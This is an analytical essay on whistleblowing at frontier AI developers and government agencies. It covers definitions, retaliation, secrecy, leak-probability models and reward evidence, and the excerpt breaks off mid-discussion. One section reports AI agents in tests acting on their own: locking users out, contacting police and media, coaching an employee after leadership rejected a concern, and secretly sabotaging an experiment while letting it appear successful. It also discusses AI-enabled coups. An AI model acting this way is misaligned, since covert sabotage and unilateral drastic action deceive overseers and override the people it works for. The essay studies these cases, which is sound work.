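# Whistleblowing as a check on AI developers and governments

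## What whistleblowing is and why AI companies and governments are hard to watch from outside

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of illegal, dangerous or illegitimate conduct inside an organisation, by someone who works or used to work there, to a person or body that may be able to act on it. In artificial intelligence (AI), it mainly concerns frontier developers (the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models) and the government agencies that use those models or supervise their makers. Much of the work in both places is secret, so a report from an employee is one of the few ways that someone with the power to stop a danger or an abuse can learn of it.

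The definition adapts one from *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, which refers to "illegal, immoral or illegitimate" practices under the employer's control. Here "dangerous" replaces "immoral" because many of the complaints about AI developers concern risk to the public.

Near and Miceli divide whistleblowing into four elements: a whistleblower, a complaint, someone who receives it, and the organisation it is about. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the conduct, so an engineer who takes a worry about an unsafe launch to the board is a whistleblower, while a chief executive who cancels the launch is not. A director outvoted by the rest of the board is a harder case, because she has a formal say in the decision but can't change it alone. People whose job is to find wrongdoing also count. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department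 auditor who complained of an involuntary transfer after he reported a contractor's pricing of aircraft parts. Safety researchers at AI companies are in much the same position, because the company pays them to look for hazards in its own models.

"Illegitimate" is the least obvious word in the definition. Near and Miceli take it from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation acts legitimately when its members and the wider society accept its authority to act that way. Some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, but the rule lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept it. What counts as legitimate therefore changes over time, and two honest people in the same company can disagree about it.

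### Leaks, resignations, letters and dissent

An employee who disagrees with a decision the company is entitled to make, and argues for a better one, is expressing ordinary dissent. In late 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether future models should stay inside the company and whether training should continue at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays reporting by the news site Axios. The debate was dissent, but Axios learned of it from more than two dozen people, and any of them who shared confidential discussions without permission were also leaking.

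A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whether or not it reveals wrongdoing. For example, someone leaked the text of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated privately. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, attacks the draft because it would make it very hard for the government to halt dangerous training, but lobbying for a bad bill is lawful. Whistleblowing and leaking overlap, but an engineer who reports wrongdoing to her own board is a whistleblower who leaks nothing. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, uses "government whistleblowing" only for the unauthorised acquisition and disclosure of classified information. By that definition, every government whistleblower is a leaker, and an official who goes to an inspector general is not a whistleblower. Near and Miceli's broader definition covers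 both the engineer and the official.

Public resignation is a form of exit, often in protest. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay on the company's culture in *The Atlantic*. In the passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he criticises OpenAI's pace and overconfidence but doesn't expose any hidden act. Open letters are usually even less like whistleblowing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. They were asking for a policy, as were the AI employees who called for a "right to warn" the public in 2024.

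These categories are hard to apply from outside a company. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company said the researchers had mishandled information, while a member of Congress described them as whistleblowers. OpenAI did not identify the information, so nobody outside could tell which description was right.

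### Reports, protection and retaliation

An internal report goes to someone within the organisation, such as a manager, a hotline or the board, and an external report goes to an outside body, such as a regulator, a legislature or the press. Some scholars held that only external reports are whistleblowing. Near and Miceli include both because, they argue, any complaint about wrongdoing may threaten the organisation's authority structure. They leave the question of how much the two differ to later research. One type of report often follows the other, as when a person complains to an ombudsman, gets no adequate response and goes public. If her employer then punishes her, she may file a new complaint about the punishment.

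Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone for reporting. Dismissal is the obvious form. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, also lists punitive transfers, harassment, reduced duties, withheld promotions and the threat of any of these.

A protected disclosure is a report that meets a statute's conditions, so that retaliation for it is unlawful. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, a disclosure must usually concern a subject that the statute covers and go through an accepted channel. An employee who reports a fact to a regulator may therefore be protected, while a colleague who posts the same fact online is not. Protection seldom prevents a dismissal, but it typically lets the employee sue or file a complaint with an agency afterwards to seek compensation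 or reinstatement, as the legal think tank LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

### What outsiders cannot see

The most capable models at any moment are often ones the public has never used, and outsiders learn about them when the developer chooses to tell them. In March 2026 Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that a model it had not yet released would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, drawing on the same Axios reporting, describes the unreleased systems at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than those on sale. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

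Outsiders also see little of developers' test results. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed publicly. The average score was 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for steps to reduce them, and 15 per cent for the effects of the models once in use. The scores are two years old and based on reports the developers supplied themselves, but there is little sign of improvement since. The April instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI companies as growing less transparent as their models grew more powerful, with no federal transparency requirement to stop them.

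Outside testers fill only part of this gap. The developer decides how much time and access they get, and may also pay them or restrict what they publish. Researchers who test a public model without an arrangement with the developer can lose their accounts, because many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research.

Trade secret law gives the companies a general reason to refuse to disclose information. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Katyal's 2018 law review article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that some courts have denied criminal defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier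 model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help a hostile government or a terrorist group reproduce it.

When a government uses a model for classified work, state secrecy is added to the developer's own. An official who discloses classified information without permission commits a crime in some circumstances, but not all, according to a reference article published by Salem Press. Apparent leaks can also mislead, because many are authorised disclosures that decision makers pass off as leaks to test opinion or avoid blame. Newspaper readers have no reliable way to tell whether an official spoke out of alarm or on instructions.

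### What insiders see

An auditor examines what a company produces on request, at an agreed time. An employee who is already there when the request arrives can see whether the team ran a test in full or cut it short before a launch, and whether a worrying result reached the people who made the decision. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that insiders are probably the only way the public or a regulator could learn whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards at all. Several companies publish their standards, but outsiders cannot see the meetings and code repositories where compliance happens.

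Insiders also hear what their superiors believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as writing that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear of catastrophe in private. An audit of documents would not have revealed this. Coxon's account is one man's testimony about conversations that nobody else can check, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, publicly replied that Coxon was correct.

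Employees can alert a regulator to breaches that its inspectors cannot find. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) calls whistleblower programmes a potential "force multiplier", because a rule that the agency has no means of checking becomes enforceable once someone inside reports the breach. Ganz and Koch, citing Katyal's article, write that in other industries whistleblower protections surface 40 per cent of fraud and internal audits 16.5 per cent. These figures should be applied to AI with care, because fraud is a crime with a victim and usually a trail of payments, while an employee's belief that a model is unsafe is a forecast, and there may be no document to confirm or refute it.

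An insider can be wrong, too. Near and Miceli observe that managers who reject a complaint sometimes have information that the complainant lacks. A tester who sees an alarming result may not know that another team has already fixed the fault. Insiders know more than outsiders about the part of the company they work in, but they don't necessarily know what the company as a whole is doing.

### Danger without illegality

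The typical whistleblower law is written for an employee who sees the employer break the law and tells the authorities. Frontier AI often does not fit this case, because legislatures have not yet prohibited much of what insiders fear.

In an example from LawAI, safety tests show that a model, after slight manipulation of its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to warn the government. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers most of the relevant workforce, protects employees who report a violation of a law or regulation. If the release violated neither, the statute would not stop the company from firing her for the warning. Bommasani and colleagues describe a more everyday case, in which a company releases a model without following the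 protocol in its own safety policy. The release may be legal even if it is plainly risky and breaks the company's promise.

Trade secret law has the same gap. A federal statute grants immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee in LawAI's example would therefore lack immunity under the federal statute as well as protection against dismissal under the state one.

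A legislature can close the gap by regulating the conduct, so that reporting it means reporting lawbreaking, or by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not any law was broken. Ganz and Koch favour wording, already law in a few states, that covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. California's SB 53 extends some such protection to employees of frontier developers.

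One argument for the older approach is that a statute gives employee, employer and judge a common standard. Experts disagree about how likely the gravest AI risks are, so a law that protects reports of danger will protect some people who are mistaken. Ganz and Koch propose a test of reasonable belief, which would protect an employee if a person of similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would have believed the same thing. Because experts are so divided, the test would probably protect a wide range of opinion. That would be a real burden on companies, but a smaller one than it seems if the protected report goes confidentially to an agency and not to newspapers.

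### The chain from knowledge to restraint

Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. An observer decides whether the activity is wrongful, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the activity, and whether to punish the observer. For whistleblowing to work as a check on an institution, someone must first know about the conduct, and the people in charge must afterwards expect that those who know may talk. In the full chain, someone knows, decides to report, and finds a recipient who listens. The law then protects that person or the institution punishes her, and the institution takes all of this into account in its next decision.

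Whistleblowing can fail as a check at any of three steps. The chance that a report stops a given danger is the chance that someone knows of the danger, multiplied by the chance that a person who knows will report it, multiplied by the chance that a report leads to action. Even if each of these were four in five, which is generous, whistleblowing would stop only about half of dangers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

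The steps also affect one another. People decide whether to report partly by guessing what will happen afterwards. When the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees around 1980, about 80 per cent of respondents named the prospect of getting results as one of the two most important motives for reporting, and about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation, according to Near and Miceli. So if an agency lacks the expertise to understand a report about a model's behaviour, employees who hear of the outcome will be less likely to report the next problem.

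Executives who expect exposure may drop a plan that they could not defend in public. They may instead keep the plan, put less of it in writing and tell fewer people. Whistleblowing then fails as a check because hardly anyone knows about the plan.

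## How many people know, and how secrecy and automation reduce their number

An institution can make disclosure of its misconduct less likely by telling fewer people. Suppose that n people know of the misconduct and that each has the same probability p of disclosing it, whatever the others do. The chance that one person stays silent is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one discloses is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

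If each person who knows has a 0.2 per cent chance of disclosing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 86 per cent when 1,000 people know and about 4 per cent when 20 do. Even a law that doubled everyone's chance of disclosing would raise the figure for the group of 20 only to about 8 per cent. To reach 86 per cent, each of the 20 would have to be nearly fifty times as likely to disclose as before.

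### Why colleagues do not act independently

The formula assumes that each person decides independently, but colleagues share loyalties. Suppose that in half of organisations the staff are so loyal that nobody would disclose anything, and that in the other half p is 0.4 per cent. The average is still 0.2 per cent, but the chance of a disclosure from a group of 1,000 falls from 86 per cent to 49 per cent. Anything that moves everyone's p together has this effect, including a shared belief that a rival company would be worse.

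When everyone wants a secret out but would prefer someone else to take the risk, each additional person who knows it gives the others a reason to hold back. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In a simple version, suppose the harm a person suffers by disclosing is half the benefit he or she gets from the secret coming out. With two people, the equilibrium is for each to disclose with a probability of 50 per cent, so the secret gets out 75 per cent of the time. With 1,000 people, each one's probability drops to about 0.07 per cent, and the secret gets out about half the time. In the game, everyone knows how many others know, which is often untrue in a secretive organisation, but the result shows that a secret is not always more likely to get out when more people know it.

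One disclosure can also prompt more. This doesn't change the chance that someone goes first, but a report is harder to dismiss when other witnesses support it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) offers an explanation for why that support often fails to appear. In Ercole's mathematical model of British public hospitals, managers weigh a report partly by how many colleagues back it, but colleagues who give evidence expose their own conduct to investigators. When the problem is widespread, every potential witness has something to lose, and people who privately believe the report stay silent. Protecting the whistleblower's job can then produce more reports without getting any more of them accepted, so Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who come forward. The paper is theoretical, but the same difficulty could easily arise at an AI company, where the people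 able to confirm that a team cut a safety test short may be the team members responsible.

### How long large secrets last

The 0.2 per cent above is only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from real cases to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come out long ago. He used three secrets that insiders exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

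| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes treated leaks as random events that arrive at a steady rate. If N people keep a secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it has come out after t years is 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)). For each of three secrets that had come out, he assumed at least an even chance of exposure by that time and solved for the lowest p consistent with that. He then used the smallest of the three values to calculate the largest group that could keep the risk of exposure below 5 per cent. The limit was 2,531 people for five years, 1,257 for ten and 125 for a century.

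These rates are far below 0.2 per cent. For a group of 1,000, the chance of a disclosure in any one year would be about 0.4 per cent at the PRISM rate and about 22 per cent at the FBI rate. This range is too wide for estimating how long a particular company could hide something.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, finds several faults in Grimes's method. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did, so the sample may make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Grimes acknowledged this risk but thought his other assumptions outweighed it. He also counted whole institutions, including the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing of PRISM. He did this to get a low estimate of p. If only 300 people knew, p would be about a hundred times higher. But he counted whole institutions again when he tested the conspiracy theories.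 For the supposed moon-landing hoax, he included all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, while Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough.

Hagen's other main objection is that leaks often fail to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Little changed until Snowden produced proof. Grimes assumed that any leak ends a secret, so his estimate is closer to the rate of successful exposures. The rate at which people try to disclose must be higher.

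*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) also replaced a faulty formula for groups whose size changes over time. The original formula implied that the chance of exposure eventually falls as the people involved die, but in the corrected version it can only rise. The main results assumed a group of constant size, so the error does not affect them. The magazine Little Atoms agreed that the error made little difference, but described the model as a standard probability curve based on improbable assumptions. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model to the pandemic using the 2016 rate, so it adds no evidence about p.

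The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that secrets last mainly because few people know them, and Grimes and his critic largely agree on this. An institution that wants to hide something is also better off limiting who learns of it than moving people out afterwards, because employees who leave take what they know with them.

### Restricted access and classified projects

Under a need-to-know rule, employees see only the information their task requires. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison officer between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided operations into compartments so that any one leak would reveal little. People can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. For example, an engineer who cleans data for a model may not know that the model has a concealed purpose. In the formula, n is the number of people who understand the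 misconduct, which can be much smaller than the number who worked on it.

AI developers have a good reason to restrict access, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. Developers usually defend against theft by letting fewer people see the weights, code and test results, and by logging what those people open. Restricting access reduces n, and logging probably reduces p, because it helps the company identify whoever talked. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a given restriction prevents theft or shields a decision from criticism.

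A classified project would further reduce the number of people who know. Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks). The technical teams would be the first to learn of a danger. She recommends that they report test results at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. The reports would go to a board, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team. She also proposes a dissent channel in which a surrogate speaks for objectors to keep them anonymous. The channel would have to resolve complaints, not merely record them.

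These measures would inform more people without making anything public. But most of those people would still work for the same project and might share its loyalties, so they would add less protection than the same number of outsiders.

### Automation and the loss of witnesses

Secrecy rules keep information from employees, and automation can remove the need for those employees. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as AI takes over research and development, staff may lose the detailed knowledge of daily operations that they need to recognise misconduct. An engineer who writes training code herself would notice an unexplained change to it, but she may miss the change if she only approves a summary of what an AI agent did.

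This shift is well under way at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In September Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and neither is a count of people. A company can automate most of its programming and still employ as many researchers as before. Automation reduces n only if fewer people follow the work closely, which seems likely, but nobody outside the company has measured it. AI agents also leave detailed logs, so a single employee who reads the right one may have better evidence than a dozen people who remember a meeting.

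*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the argument to seizures of power. Someone who wants to take over a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or warn others. If AI systems can do their work, a small group could attempt a takeover with few human helpers, which would remove the check that soldiers and officials provided.

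People can check misconduct by refusing to take part in it, as well as by disclosing it. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, summarises earlier experiments in which people were more likely to request profitable misconduct from an AI agent than from a human one, and the AI agents were more likely to comply. In the paper's own experiment, participants could tell a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls, at the possible expense of a charity. The paper concludes that third-party observers can contain the harm, which is encouraging but requires somebody to be watching.

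### Could AI systems report wrongdoing themselves?

AI agents now have access to much of what employees used to see, and in tests some have reported wrongdoing on their own initiative. Anthropic described this in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's testing published at its release. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities*, the behaviour appeared when testers showed the model egregious wrongdoing by its users, gave it a command line and told it something like "take initiative". The model then frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to the media and the police.

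*AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic reported seeing whistleblowing only in scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic still called the behaviour unintended and advised against giving such models powerful tools in settings where they might come across apparent evidence of grave wrongdoing.

Models don't react consistently. In one test from *Why did my model do that?*, a set of investigations into model behaviour, a model had to improve an email to investors for a company in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to surveil and target the population. The model sometimes added its concerns to the email, sometimes refused the task, and sometimes improved the email as instructed.

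The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in July on a simulation in which Claude raised a concern with Anthropic's leadership. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected it. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on blowing the whistle. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, accepted that the motives might be ethical but called the episode "clearly an example of AI out of control".

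Other models acted in secret. In tests published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and sabotaged it by replacing key values with zeros. It let the run appear successful and admitted the change only when the testers asked directly. A person who did this would be a saboteur, not a whistleblower, because the people in charge would have learned nothing they could act on.

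*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers should give models an approved reporting channel and train them to use it well. In one example, an agent working on a training pipeline finds that an outside account can reach unreleased models and that the agent's user has switched off the security alerts. The agent reports this to the company without telling the user. A human colleague might never have opened the relevant file, or might have feared for her career too much to report it.

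False alarms are a serious objection to letting AI agents report misconduct. Suppose agents complete a million tasks, ten of which involve real misconduct, and wrongly raise an alarm on one in every thousand innocent tasks. Even if they catch all ten real cases, reviewers will receive about a hundred false reports for each true one. Many of the false reports would come from missing context. The essay describes an agent that finds three safety tests deleted, which looks like a cover-up until the agent checks the records and learns that engineers had replaced faulty tests with better ones. Better training could lower the error rate, but colleagues who know their software may report them could still come to distrust it and one another. Someone could also plant evidence to damage a rival.

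Copies of one model share the same training, so they aren't independent witnesses, and a developer that trains the model not to report lowers p for all of them at once. The company could also sabotage the reporting channel, as the essay acknowledges. Sending reports to an outside recipient would make sabotage harder but could expose confidential information, and firms have little reason to do it unless regulators require it. For now, AI reporting looks more useful against a rogue employee than against executives who control the model's training and the reporting channel.

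## When an insider decides to report

An insider who knows of misconduct has to weigh what a report might achieve against what it might cost her. Written as an inequality, she reports if

q(V + W) > rR

where q is the chance that someone with the power to act believes the report and does so, V is the value she puts on that result, W is any reward she would then receive, r is the chance of retaliation and R is what retaliation would cost her. V can be entirely unselfish. It is the most she would give up, in money, to see the danger stopped.

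Suppose retaliation would cost an engineer $2 million in pay and shares, which is plausible at a company where staff hold much of their wealth in equity, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI. She thinks the chance of retaliation is 60 per cent and the chance that her report succeeds is 25 per cent. The expected cost is 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million, so V + W must exceed $1.2 million ÷ 0.25, or $4.8 million. Halving the chance of retaliation or doubling the chance of success would lower that threshold to $2.4 million. An agency that understands the reports it receives can therefore encourage reporting as much as a law against retaliation does.

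The chances of success and punishment may also be linked. In Ercole's model of British hospitals, managers punish a whistleblower only if they reject the report, so r equals 1 − q. The engineer would then need V + W to exceed $6 million with a 25 per cent chance of success, but only $2 million with a 50 per cent chance. Real employers sometimes punish people whose reports succeed, so the true effect of a better chance of success probably lies between this calculation and the earlier one.

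### What reporting costs

The best recent evidence on r comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields for each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work. Many of their results are ranges because they counted unknown answers first as "no" and then as "yes".

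Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The most common forms were harassment (27–37 per cent) and unjust dismissal (20–30 per cent). At least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of about half, made little difference to roughly a third, and helped a few.

This sample contains only reports that succeeded and became famous. It leaves out people who reported without effect and people who knew but kept quiet, although Beri and Baker looked for information about silent colleagues where they could. The study therefore can't show what separates people who report from people who don't. The sample also includes two outsiders, one of them Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a Californian utility.

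Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started from frauds instead of whistleblowers. They collected shareholder lawsuits against large US companies from 1996 to 2004, screened out the weak ones, and kept 216 alleged frauds. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light. By this test, the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* blew the whistle on Enron. Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually credits, spoke up when the scandal was already emerging.

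Employees exposed 17 per cent (27 cases) of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Of the whistleblowers whose names became known, 82 per cent (apparently 14 of 17) said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

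The proportion was the same among drug-company employees. In *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) studied people who had sued over fraud against the US government. They identified 42 whistleblowers in 17 federal cases settled between 2001 and 2009, which recovered more than $6 billion, according to Bankhead (2010). Of the 26 people they interviewed, 22 were employees of the company they accused (Brigham and Women's Hospital, *Whistleblowers Report Substantial Stresses, Limited Support When Helping Expose Health Care Fraud*). HealthDay's *For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often Follows* (2010) reports that 82 per cent of these insiders came under pressure from their employers, including dismissal, intimidation and blackballing.

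All three studies cover only people who reported. Cases with severe retaliation may be more likely to reach the newspapers or the courts, which would make r look too high. But the studies also omit people who expected severe retaliation and stayed silent, which would make r look too low. A reasonable guess for r is 60 to 80 per cent for someone whose name becomes known. At 80 per cent, the engineer's V + W would have to exceed $6.4 million.

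Anonymity lowers r, because an employer has to know whom to punish. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers (13 per cent) sought it, and two of those, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. But a list of famous whistleblowers tends to leave out those who stayed anonymous. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 37 per cent of employees concealed their identity, by the paper's detailed count (its introduction gives 45 per cent). Anonymity can also reduce q if investigators can't ask the source further questions.

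### From internal to external reports

Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone outside, which means at least ten of the 15 who began internally later reported externally. Most first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so the delay came mainly from the organisation's response rather than the whistleblower's indecision.

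The pattern suggests that q was low inside these organisations, but the sample exaggerates how low. When a manager fixes a problem after an internal report, there is usually no scandal and nobody adds the employee to a list of notable whistleblowers. Still, Beri and Baker found that at least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. They reported anyway, so the doubt is presumably at least as common among people who stayed silent.

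### Motives

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied (87 per cent) had an apparent moral motive, and the evidence for the other four was unclear. Because whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at what colleagues in the same position had done. Morality was the sole motive for between 7 and 37 per cent, a wide range because evidence on other motives was often missing. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial motive.

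Kesselheim's interviewees gave similar answers, citing integrity, justice and altruism as their leading motives even though the law entitled them to a share of the money recovered. But people who have sued for a share of a settlement have a reason to tell an interviewer that money was not their main motive.

Dyck and colleagues looked for motives in what people stood to gain by reporting. Avoiding legal liability seemed relevant in about 35 per cent of the cases with a named employee, since someone who helps to run a fraud may be safer exposing it than waiting for others to do so. In 29 per cent of the cases with a named employee, there was a wrongful dismissal suit. It was unclear from the records whether those companies had fired people for complaining internally or the employees had gone public in revenge for being fired.

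Whistleblowers therefore tend to have a high V, and often a private motive as well. A colleague who stays silent may care just as much about the danger but have a larger mortgage or less faith in the regulator. Few of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers worried about harming the organisation, but nearly half or more faced a loss of social standing, a harm that a ban on dismissal does not reduce.

The inequality also assumes that people calculate calmly. Half of Kesselheim's 26 interviewees reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. Beri and Baker think distress helps explain why so few people in their sample sought anonymity.

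### Whether rewards raise reporting

The strongest evidence from real cases concerns the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the federal government. If the suit succeeds, the citizen receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. These suits are possible much more often in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent of those in other industries.

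They also tested whether something else about healthcare could explain the gap. Employees in other regulated industries were no more likely than average to expose fraud, so a general sensitivity to wrongdoing in such industries did not explain it. Flatter hierarchies, which might let more employees see what executives do, did not explain it either. The share of lawsuits that were frivolous was lower in healthcare than elsewhere, so rewards did not seem to have encouraged baseless claims. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 27 employee cases, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that money has no influence.

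Three settled cases paid rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, although such suits took five to ten years. At a 25 per cent chance of success, a $35 million reward has an expected value of $8.75 million before accounting for the delay, enough to satisfy the engineer's inequality if V were zero.

Job protection seemed to do less. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened it for employees of listed companies, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18 to 13 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent over the same period, which could have lowered the employees' share even if employees exposed as many frauds as before.

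An experiment can separate the effects of money and public opinion more cleanly. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, recruited 324 students in California and put some of them into small firms, each with a manager and two employees. The manager could break a rule to make money for everyone in the firm at the expense of six other students, who played the public. Each employee said in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. An employee who reported lost $2.50, and the manager lost $7.

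Butler and colleagues varied whether whistleblowers received a reward of 10 units, whether the public knew that the misconduct had cost it money, and whether members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The table gives the percentage of employees who chose to report.

| Condition | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no messages | 21% | 61% |
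| Public unaware of its loss, messages | 6% | 31% |
| Public aware of its loss, no messages | 25% | 19% |
| Public aware of its loss, messages | 22% | 55% |

Rewards raised reporting substantially in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, where the public knew of its loss but could not comment, reporting was slightly lower with a reward than without one, though the difference was well within chance. Critics of rewards fear that payment "crowds out" conscience: people who would have reported on principle may hold back if being paid makes them look or feel mercenary. Butler and colleagues conclude that crowding out should not worry policymakers. That is too confident, because the fourth condition was the one in which private conscience could most affect the decision to report. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards increase reporting but that experiments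 have produced conflicting results on crowding out.

The possibility of messages had opposite effects depending on whether people knew they had lost money. With a reward available, it raised reporting from 19 to 55 per cent when they knew and cut it from 61 to 31 per cent when they did not. Employees apparently expected to be seen as heroes in the first case and informers in the second. Only left-leaning students responded this way, and a further 153 students at a more conservative university in Texas showed the same political difference. The percentages are rough because each condition had only 14 to 28 employees.

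In the experiment, a report always succeeded and carried a small, certain cost of 5 units, so q was 1 and rR was 5. With a reward, reporting left an employee 5 units better off, yet 44 of the 80 employees in those conditions declined to report. For most of them V must have been negative, perhaps because they felt loyal to the manager or disliked informing. A reward at an AI company would have to overcome the same reluctance.

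The public usually cannot see the harm from a skipped safety test, so confidential reporting with a reward seems like the best combination. However, the established reward schemes pay a percentage of a penalty or of money recovered, so they pay nothing to an insider who reports a dangerous decision that breaks no law.

### Why one person hesitates where many would act

Suppose 50 engineers each privately believe that a planned launch is unsafe. Their employer could easily dismiss one of them, but dismissing all 50 would stop the work and attract the press. Each would sign a warning with the other 49, but not alone. A survey that revealed their agreement would not solve the problem, because whoever signed first would still be exposed if the others did not sign.

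In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) analyses a possible solution that he calls a social assurance contract. People sign a fixed statement and give it to an administrator, such as an independent lawyer or a regulator. The administrator publishes all the names together once enough people have signed. If too few do, nobody learns who signed.

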